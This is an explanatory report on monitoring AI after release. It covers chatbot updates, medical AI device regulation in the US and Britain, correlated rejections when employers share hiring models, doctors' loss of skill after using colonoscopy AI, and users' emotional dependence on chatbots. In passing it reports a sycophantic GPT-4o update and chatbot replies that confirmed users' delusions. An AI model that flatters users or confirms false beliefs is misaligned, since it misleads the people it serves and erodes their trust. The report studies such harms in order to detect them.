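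AI companies could do much better with little effort. A chatbot's complaint button could automatically attach a code for the exact model version, so users wouldn't need to know it. The alternative is to work out the version from the date of the conversation, but nearly a third of the AI device reports in MAUDE had no event date.

The code would not capture the effect of a user's earlier conversations or the chatbot's memory. Investigators can also test leftover vials from a suspect batch, but outsiders cannot test a withdrawn chatbot unless the company keeps a working copy and gives them access.

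### Influenza vaccines

Manufacturers change the strains in influenza vaccines most years but keep the brand name. In April 2010, Australia suspended seasonal flu vaccination for children under five after an increase in seizures caused by fever. Investigators traced the increase to one brand, Fluvax, whose earlier versions had not prompted the same concern.

Australia later built a programme, AusVaxSafety, that texts people a few days after vaccination to ask how they feel. The European Medicines Agency replaced small yearly trials of the new formulations with closer monitoring of the first people vaccinated each season. Both are meant to detect an unusual number of reactions early enough to protect people not yet vaccinated.

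Surveying people directly lets regulators calculate how common a reaction is, because they know how many people replied. If 2% of people normally get a fever, 1,000 replies should include about 20 cases, and a doubling to 40 would be easy to notice. A survey of this size would miss rare reactions, so regulators also need ordinary reports.

An AI company could survey a random sample of the first users of each new version and publish the results. Such a survey might have detected the flattery of April 2025, but only if it asked about more than whether users liked the replies, since users did like them. It would not detect slow harms such as dependence, because it can only pick up reactions that appear within days, as fever does after a flu shot.

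### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer that significantly changes an approved device normally has to go back to the regulator. A predetermined change control plan lets it get a range of future changes approved at the start. The FDA issued guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. A plan sets out the changes, the methods for making and controlling them, and an assessment of their effects, according to the minutes of a UK advisory body (*Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission into the Regulation of AI*, 2026).

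For example, the maker of software that finds tumours on scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The maker could agree to test each new version on a fixed set of scans and release it only if it still found at least 90% of the tumours. If a version met this standard, the maker could release it without another full review, unless the maker also claimed it could predict survival.

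For chatbots, the useful part of such a plan is that the company commits to it before anyone sees the results. A company that had promised to block any update above a certain rate of flattery could not later decide that good user ratings mattered more. But a plan can catch only the problems its tests measure. OpenAI's tests of April 2025 did not cover sycophancy, so a plan built on them would have let the GPT-4o update through.

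The main difficulty is that a general-purpose model has no single stated purpose against which a regulator can check a change, as tumour software does. Retraining the model to write better code may also alter how it responds to someone in distress. Nobody could list every change in behaviour beforehand, so a plan for such a model would probably have to set limits on results, such as the rate of harmful replies in a list of sensitive situations.

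### Plans in the US and Britain in late 2026

The FDA has asked how hospitals and other organisations evaluate AI devices in use, and it has now contracted ECRI, a US nonprofit that works on patient safety, to help develop a way to measure how these devices perform over time in hospitals. ECRI's head announced the contract on 18 November 2026 without giving its value or a timetable, and ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI and has begun to receive them.

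The network can collect striking single failures, while repeated measurement can find the kind of poor performance that went unnoticed in Epic's model. As of November, though, the measurement project was a plan and had produced no data.

Britain has gone further, at least formally. In September 2025 its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The Commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses (HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*, 2026), and 65% of respondents wanted more done to monitor products after they go on sale. People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so the figure doesn't measure opinion among doctors or the public.

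According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the Commission's report of 10 September 2026 recommended monitoring AI devices throughout their working lives, strengthening enforcement powers, and giving the public a way to look up safety information on a specific device, including any adverse incidents. It also proposed staged authorisation, in which a new model starts under close supervision and gains wider approval as evidence comes in. This is more promising for fast-changing products than a single approval, if each stage is long enough for harms to appear.

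The Commission found that manufacturers classify many AI products themselves as Class I, the lowest-risk group, so regulators know little about them. It also recommended regular performance reports and improvements to Yellow Card, the UK's scheme for reporting suspected harms from medicines and devices. Yellow Card already covers AI devices, but many clinicians do not know this, according to *AI in healthcare*, the law firm Browne Jacobson's commentary on the Commission's findings.

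On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations, and the MHRA opened applications for a new phase of its AI testing programme, this time on monitoring products after they are sold (Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026). The government's acceptance does not itself change the law. UK device regulations do not yet formally provide for predetermined change control plans, although the MHRA supports their use.

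Some of the AI tools most like chatbots are not regulated as medical devices. HTN reports that recent MHRA guidance confirms this, under current rules, for certain tools that only transcribe or summarise consultations, or draft letters for a clinician to review. These tools could still hurt patients, for example by leaving an allergy out of a summary.

### Would heavier surveillance delay useful devices?

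Monitoring costs money, and rules that are too strict could keep a good device from patients who need it. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), from the US think tank Paragon Health Institute, makes this case and proposes concentrating monitoring on AI devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. It also argues that expensive monitoring would favour rich hospital systems over small ones. The FDA has acknowledged that it lacks the resources to greatly expand surveillance.

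Paragon proposes two cheaper methods. For devices that adapt as they receive new data, the manufacturer would periodically rerun the original approval tests, doing so less and less often if the results stayed stable. For devices with built-in randomness, such as those based on language models, hospitals would pool summary data on errors and poor outcomes in a shared registry, without exchanging patients' records.

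Rerunning old tests is an easy way to check whether software has changed, but it cannot detect changes in the patients because the test data stay the same. A registry can reveal those changes because hospitals could use it to compare their results and see that a device was performing badly at one of them.

The weakness in Paragon's approach is how it chooses devices for extra monitoring. It defines unpredictability as giving different outputs for identical inputs, and it cites Epic's sepsis model as an infamous AI error. But the first version of that model was a fixed formula that always gave the same score for the same data. On a strict reading of Paragon's definition, it would not have received the extra monitoring. Choosing devices by how much harm a wrong answer could do and how many patients they affect would have included it.

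The objection is stronger against extra testing before approval than against measurement afterwards, which need not delay a launch. Ren and colleagues found that companies had recalled 7.8% of AI devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, but the gap was much smaller and very uncertain after they accounted for other differences between the devices. This is weak evidence for requiring more studies before approval. Comparing predictions with outcomes that hospitals already record would cost less than a new trial for every device, and it would have revealed the first Epic model's problems much sooner.

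## Shared models that reject the same people

An employer can't tell from its own files whether other employers rejected the same applicants, whereas a hospital can check a sepsis model against its own patients' records. This matters when many employers use the same or similar algorithms, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture.

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject a given qualified applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use one model that gives each applicant the same result everywhere, the chance is 1 in 10. Among a million qualified people who apply to all five, about 10 would be rejected everywhere if the mistakes were independent, compared with about 100,000 if the employers shared the model.

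Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If two systems have the same error rate p, and their errors have correlation r, the chance that both fail on the same person is

p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that both systems fail when their errors are independent, and the second is the chance added by the correlation. With p = 0.1, raising r from 0 to 0.6 increases the total from 1% to 6.4%. If the first system wrongly rejects someone, the second has a 64% chance of doing the same when r is 0.6, compared with 10% when r is 0.

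An employer's own audit cannot detect whether other employers reject the same people. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, give the example of three companies and ten excellent candidates. If all three companies wrongly reject the same two people, those two get no offers. If each company rejects two people but no two companies reject the same person, everyone gets at least two offers. Each company's error rate is 20% in both cases, so its audit gives the same result.

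### Four million applications through one vendor

The best evidence from real hiring comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026). It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current employees from random people in its database, then used the model to decide whether to recommend each applicant. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

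On average, the models declined to recommend 41.8% of applications. The team counts these as rejections, although it does not know what each employer did next. Positions drew about 2,400 applications on average, so recruiters probably reviewed few of the rejected applications themselves.

If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four. The actual figure was 10%. Among people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, but that is only about 21 of 522 people. For every number of applications, rejection from all positions was also more common than a more careful baseline calculated from each position's own rejection rate.

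Shared models explain little of the excess. Employers shared 42 of the models, but very few people applied to two employers that used the same one. A more likely cause is that pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days. One poor set of results could therefore affect almost a year of applications, even to jobs that used different models.

Some of these people may have been weak candidates whom independent recruiters would also have rejected. The team had no outside measure of ability and used as a comparison an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what independent decisions would produce. But Kline and colleagues had designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, which removes the main reason separate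 recruiters would agree. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the excess at pymetrics came from using a single vendor.

The team also had pymetrics run a sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Of the 939 people with results, even the least successful passed 52 models. When the simulation limited people to models similar to those they had faced, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent. This suggests the harm was mostly a longer and more discouraging job search, since an applicant who kept trying different models could eventually pass one.

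Combining employers' data can also hide racial disparities in individual positions. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.9, which is above the 0.8 threshold US regulators usually use. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found that 10.6% of positions fell below that threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. Those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. A monitor therefore needs to check each job separately for discrimination and follow each person across jobs to detect repeated rejection.

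These findings appeared more than three years after the last application in the data. They also depended on a vendor that was willing to share its records and had no veto over the results.

### Products that fail on the same cases

Failures can also be correlated across products from different companies. Toups and colleagues used a 2020 to 2022 audit of commercial systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others. The audit covered eleven datasets and three types of task, with three competing products for each task. The table gives one dataset per task. The fourth column shows how often all three products would fail if their errors were independent, calculated by multiplying their error rates.

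| Task | Dataset | Error rates of the three products | All three fail, if independent | All three fail, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spoken commands | DIGIT | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Recognising emotions in faces | RAFDB | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Judging the sentiment of text | WAIMAI | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Updates did little for the cases that every product got wrong. These cases made up 27% of the errors that an improving product could have fixed, but only about 10% of the errors it did fix. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's sentiment product became more accurate on the WAIMAI dataset. It corrected its errors on 78 texts that all three products had misjudged, but began to misjudge 78 others that its two competitors already got wrong.

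Models may fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone. In a separate test on 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists agreed in their successes and failures even more than two AI models did. On the photographs both dermatologists got right, the models failed together no more often than chance would predict. But difficulty alone does not easily explain why the models' excess of joint failures over chance was greatest for the darkest skin, since the dermatologists' excess did not differ significantly by skin tone.

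The audit tested commercial products on standard test sets. It shows that when one product misinterprets a user's input, the others may do no better, but it doesn't measure how many real users this happened to.

### Whether better language models make the same mistakes

An employer might hope to avoid the problem by choosing a different language model from its competitors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different the models are. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 349 models and the other from 71, and had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

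When two models both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the collection of 71 models, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In the larger collection, where most questions had ten options, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

More accurate models agreed more in their mistakes, even after the team accounted for shared developers. In the collection of 71 models, when one model in an otherwise average pair was one standard deviation more accurate, the pair's agreement was about 5.5 percentage points higher. The questions may explain part of this, because accurate models err mostly on hard questions, where one wrong answer may be especially tempting, or on questions where the answer key is wrong. The résumé ratings showed a similar pattern, although accuracy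 there was measured against subjective human ratings.

Kim and colleagues then used real résumés to simulate hiring in which each employer interviewed its top 25% of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked people independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all 20 used the same model, 75% would get none, because every employer would interview the same people.

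This is laboratory evidence on models from 2025 or earlier. The pymetrics records cover real decisions, but those decisions came from models trained on game results. The case that today's language models would reject the same people for real jobs therefore combines evidence from two different technologies.

Language models may also give similar replies when a request has no right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They turned each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. One model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

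These numbers are hard to interpret without a suitable baseline. Replies to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but they are a poor baseline because any two answers to the same question will share a topic and vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues measured pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs from the original study did so two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. When 15 newer models were asked for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of their replies compared it to a river.

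Neither study included human answers to the same requests, so this evidence cannot show whether models are more alike than human writers. Changing the instructions also reliably produced more varied replies. Because a metaphor cannot be wrong, the studies do not show whether better models agree more in their mistakes.

### When a more accurate algorithm leads to worse hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing an accurate algorithm can fail to improve decisions overall. In their model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can use either its own recruiter, who judges candidates independently of the other firm's recruiter, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

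Suppose only one of three applicants is excellent. A recruiter has a two-thirds chance of ranking her first, and a one-sixth chance each of ranking her second or third. The algorithm has an 80% chance of ranking her first, and a 10% chance each of ranking her second or third.

| Firms' choices | Chance that each firm hires her | Chance that either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 45.8% each | 91.7% |
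| One uses the algorithm | 54.2% with the algorithm, 40.8% with the recruiter | 95.0% |
| Both use the algorithm | 45.0% each | 90.0% |

In one example, two firms each hire one person from the same applicants, using either their own recruiters or a shared algorithm. Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it, but both end up slightly worse off than when they used recruiters. If the algorithm ranks the best candidate third, neither firm hires her, whereas the second firm's recruiter often corrects a mistake by the first's.

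Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, under two fairly mild conditions on how rankings go wrong, for any level of recruiter skill there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect. Their result does not cover every shared algorithm. In the example, an algorithm that ranked the best applicant first more than five-sixths of the time would do better than two recruiters. The loss may also be small. For a related hiring model, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

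Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, challenge the concern about exclusion more directly. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will be left without work whether employers use one algorithm or ninety. An applicant who ranks second at one firm can rank first at the next, because the person the first firm hired is no longer available. In the simulations by Kim and colleagues, the people who found jobs got ones they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the top applicants had more offers to choose from.

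This is a strong reply to the claim that monoculture creates unemployment. It is less relevant to fairness over a working life, because a shared algorithm could reject the same ten people in every round, while independent ones would spread the rejections across more people. It also applies only where places are limited. Everyone could have a working voice assistant or a correct diagnosis, so when every product fails on the same person, the number of people without help rises.

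### What a monitor would have to collect

An agency looking for people whom every employer rejects would first need different employers' decisions about the same applicants, linked by a coded identifier. Detecting a large effect would not require many records. If 1,000 qualified people applied to two employers that each wrongly rejected 10%, both employers would reject about 10 of the same people if their errors were independent, and about 64 if the errors had a correlation of 0.6.

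In practice, the agency would not know who was qualified, so it would also need a register of which employer used which model and when. It could then compare employers filling similar jobs. If two employers with the same model rejected the same people much more often than two employers with different models did, the model would be a more likely explanation than the applicants. The register would have to name the language model behind each vendor's product, or the agency might treat two products built on the same model as independent. Like comparisons between chatbots, this method would miss faults common to all the models.

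US agencies don't collect this now. Large employers file yearly reports on the make-up of their workforce, but these contain only totals, so agencies can't use them to track an applicant from one firm to another. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' databases, which already link applicants across clients. That would be the easiest place to start, although one vendor's data can't show whether a competitor's product rejects the same people. Where privacy rules prevent linking, they suggest tracking how long people stay unemployed, which is a much cruder measure because long unemployment has many other causes.

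### Financial regulators' indicators

Financial regulators have gone furthest in deciding what such a register should contain. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published a list of possible measures in October 2025. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) includes these:

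| Indicator | What it would help to judge |
|---|---|
| Number of institutions using each common pre-trained model or data source | Whether many institutions might make similar decisions |
| Registers of critical AI services and their providers | Which services the system depends on |
| Number of critical services that rely on one provider or closely connected ones | How much a single failure could disrupt |
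| Number of systemically important institutions that use outside AI for critical operations | How far the damage could spread |
| Relative cost and performance of competing services | How easily institutions could switch |

An employment regulator could adopt nearly all of these measures with little change. However, they track shared dependence, so regulators would still have to find out whether the shared models fail together. The FSB acknowledges that direct measures of how AI models interact are not yet available, which is also a problem with algorithms that trade against one another.

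Regulators have so far collected little of this information. When the FSB surveyed its members, it received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half collected AI data every year, and none did so more often. A yearly register would miss most model version changes. Institutions also disagree about definitions. Some describe a vendor's model they have modified as their own, which would make one shared model look like several.

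Even occasional surveys can reveal a trend. The three model providers that British financial firms named most often accounted for 18% of all providers named in 2022 and 44% in 2024. Firms rated only 16% of the AI uses that relied on outside suppliers as highly important to their business, so the concentration was growing faster than the immediate danger.

The European Central Bank warned in November 2026 that institutions could face shared risks even when they used AI for different tasks (EconoTimes, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*). A register that listed only credit-scoring models, for example, would not show that a supplier also served fraud departments. In August, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, had urged institutions to prepare for disruption that hits several firms at once (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*).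 He was mainly concerned with cyberattacks, but regulators would need the same list of users to trace a shared error of judgement.

### One fix for every user

Sharing a model also has an advantage, because its maker can repair it for everyone at once. If five employers use five faulty models, somebody has to find and fix five faults. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect when outcomes depend on one algorithm than when they result from many algorithms interacting. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update showed that a central repair can also be fast.

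The same episode shows the risk, since a single update had spread the fault to everyone. ChatGPT's users reported the problem themselves, but a rejected job applicant sees only a rejection and cannot tell that the same model produced the next one.

A central repair also requires the faulty system to have a single owner. When competing products make the same mistake, as in the audit by Toups and colleagues, each company has to fix its own product, and none has a particular reason to start with the cases its competitors also get wrong. An employer that switches suppliers may encounter the same fault.

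The advantage therefore exists when a vendor can see results across its clients and has a duty to look for people whom all of them reject. Even then, correcting the model helps only future applicants. People it has already rejected would need a new assessment, and regulators could use a register of who used the model, and when, to identify which employers should offer one.

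## Dependence on AI: endoscopists' skills and chatbot users' attachment

Dependence on AI means reliance that leaves a person or institution worse off when the AI is absent or wrong. Unlike a job rejection, it usually involves no event that alerts the person affected. Measuring it requires observing people without the AI, which gets harder as more of them use it. Researchers have studied two forms in some detail: doctors' loss of skill, known as deskilling, and chatbot users' emotional dependence.

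### Colonoscopies without AI in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that this software raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

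Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies done with the software off. Four Polish centres installed it in late 2021 for a trial that switched it on some days and off others, so the same doctors kept doing some colonoscopies unaided. The team compared unaided diagnostic colonoscopies from roughly the three months before installation with those from the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 procedures with the system in place. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies in their careers.

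| | Colonoscopies | Found an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before installation, without AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After installation, without AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After installation, with AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

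If the centres had compared only days with and without AI after installation, they would have seen a gain of 2.9 percentage points with the software. But even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had unaided a few months before. That drop could be due to chance.

### Other explanations for the fall

The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and hurried doctors may miss more. The number rose mainly because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. But these totals leave out screening colonoscopies, so the doctors may have been no busier overall. Data on how long they spent inspecting each bowel would help settle this, but the team had none.

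The suspension may also have brought in different patients. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised the detection rate, while the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. But the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients in each period, so the patients from the waiting lists might still have had fewer adenomas.

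The number of advanced adenomas found, which are usually larger and easier to see, stayed at about 6 per 100 colonoscopies, which fits deskilling better than it fits healthier patients. Healthier patients should have had fewer advanced adenomas too, whereas a less attentive doctor would mostly miss small ones. This evidence is weak, though, because the totals were only about 49 before and 41 after.

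The study's biggest weakness is that it had no centres without AI for comparison, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Rates fell most at the two centres where they were highest at the start, as one would expect if those initial rates were high by chance. But that does not easily explain why the rate fell at all four centres.

The result also depends heavily on a few doctors, and might have been quite different with others in their place. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. If the women had kept their original rate, they would have found adenomas in about 26 more patients, two thirds of the whole shortfall.

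In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Budzyń and two co-authors later called their work "hypothesis-generating" in a reply published alongside a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

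### Two later studies found no loss of skill

A Japanese hospital used the software in half its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, matched 2,356 colonoscopies from the rooms without AI to the same number from the rooms with it. The study covered 53 doctors, according to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Over the three years, doctors who had started with high detection rates got better even without AI, and the others stayed about the same.

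This is useful evidence against rapid deskilling, but over three years doctors could have improved for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the study "robust evidence" but noted that it came from one hospital and that its team included developers of the software. The editorial also wrongly said that the fall in Poland was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all the Polish doctors were experienced.

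*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which doesn't require a laboratory to confirm the polyp's type.

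| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. A loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is therefore unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible. Counting only larger polyps could also hide a decline in finding tiny ones. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase, so their results are weak evidence about deskilling.

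Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest the two results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have been less vigilant only while AI was part of their routine. This is plausible, but the Japanese doctors also used AI in some rooms but not others, and their unaided detection did not decline.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. Together, the studies make a lasting loss of skill look less likely than the first headlines suggested, though a temporary drop in attention remains possible.

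### A four-week trial of ChatGPT

Emotional dependence has no equivalent of the adenoma detection rate, so researchers mostly rely on questionnaires. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment so far, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Its 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks.

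The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of using the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as being unable to cut down.

The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their condition. Those who trusted the chatbot more or found it more socially attractive also tended to be more dependent.

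The amount of use was not randomised, which is the main obstacle to reading the trial as evidence of harm. Heavy use might make people lonely, or people who are already lonely might use chatbots more. MIT Media Lab acknowledges in its summary that the study can't establish causation for duration of use or for personal traits. Every group also had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one is better or worse than using none.

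The paper's first version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reported that some conditions affected the outcomes. The revised version uses a different analysis and no longer reports these effects, so claims that voice mode or personal conversation protects users are out of date.

A smaller trial did include a group without a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for three weeks. They found no significant overall effect on people's social health and relationships. Both trials involved modest chatbot use for less than a month, so neither tests the effects of talking to a chatbot for hours a day over a year.

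### Signs of dependence in Claude conversations

Usage logs cover people who chose to rely on a chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025 to study what they call disempowerment. They use the term for conversations that leave people with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or having done things that conflict with their values. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

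One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on four-level scales from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for distorted beliefs, as when Claude confirmed a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The team could usually identify only the potential for harm, because the logs rarely include what users did afterwards.

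The team measured reliance and attachment on separate scales and treated both as risk factors. Moderate reliance meant difficulty functioning without the AI, and severe reliance meant being unable to. The team's breakdown covers 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance and 4,150 with moderate or severe attachment, each a little under 0.3% of the sample. These are shares of conversations, so they cannot be compared with OpenAI's 0.15% for heightened attachment, which is a share of weekly users. Some people asked Claude whether to shower or eat first. Others kept files to preserve an AI romantic partner's "identity" from one conversation to the next.

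The ratings are rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale, an error of one level can mean rating a pleasant habit as moderate dependence. The team also examined each conversation separately, which is a more basic problem because someone who asks for help with every decision during one bad week looks the same as someone who has done so for a year.

The team looked for change over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary ones. Signs of potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise continued over several months instead of appearing all at once, and the people who rate conversations may have changed. If a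 better model makes fewer simple mistakes, for example, users complain about them less, and emotional conversations make up a larger share of the ratings even if their number stays the same.

### What users' reactions to losing GPT-4o can show

When a company withdraws a model that people may depend on, outsiders can observe what happens. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users protested that they had lost a friend or a source of support, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. Users protested again when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

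These reactions show that some people were strongly attached to one model, an attachment that no test before release had measured. The reactions are very weak evidence of how common or harmful it was. If the 0.1% of users who still used GPT-4o daily at the end are a share of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users, there were about 900,000 of them, and 9,000 angry posts from different users would come from 1% of that group. The people who posted were also not a random sample, and the most distressed may have said nothing.

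People also complain when a company discontinues a favourite app or television programme. To show dependence, a researcher would need to know whether users became lonelier, slept worse or struggled at work after the change, and for how long. Nobody outside OpenAI had a baseline for these users. They also still had other chatbots, so the withdrawal tested attachment to GPT-4o more than dependence on chatbots in general.

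### Why dependence produces few reports

A patient whose doctor misses an adenoma goes home with a normal result. Because the AI software was switched off during the colonoscopy, the hospital would have no reason to report a device malfunction, and nobody is likely to connect the software to a cancer that develops years later. The fall in adenoma detection in Poland, if it was real, became visible only when researchers compared hundreds of colonoscopies.

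Emotional dependence also develops gradually, so there is no clear moment at which someone would file a report. And users may like what harms them. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs also scored above average, while those containing signs of regretted actions scored well below. Ratings can therefore help detect harm that users recognise, but relying on them may reward harm that users don't notice. The same weakness let the sycophantic GPT-4o update reach users.

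As adoption spreads, researchers also lose their comparison group of doctors whose performance AI hasn't affected. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the doctors in earlier trials of colonoscopy AI may already have been less vigilant on their days without it. If so, the trials compared AI with weakened human performance and exaggerated its benefit.

### Study designs that could detect it

A hospital can measure its doctors' skill before it installs an AI system. A study needs about 820 colonoscopies before and 820 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, and about 3,400 in each period for a fall half that size. No single doctor does enough in three months, so hospitals would have to pool their results.

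After installation, doctors need to do some work without AI. The Polish centres handled this well because the date determined whether the software was on, so doctors could not choose to work without it only for easy patients. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule such periods and track performance with and without AI separately. Doctors could also practise on simulations, which put no patient at risk, though people tend to concentrate harder when they know they are being tested.

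Staggered adoption provides the comparison group that the Polish study lacked. Suppose unaided detection falls from 28% to 22% at hospitals with AI, and from 28% to 25% over the same months at hospitals still waiting for it. The second fall cannot be due to AI, so the best estimate of AI's effect is 3 percentage points instead of 6. If a lottery decides which hospitals go first, the two groups should be similar in other ways.

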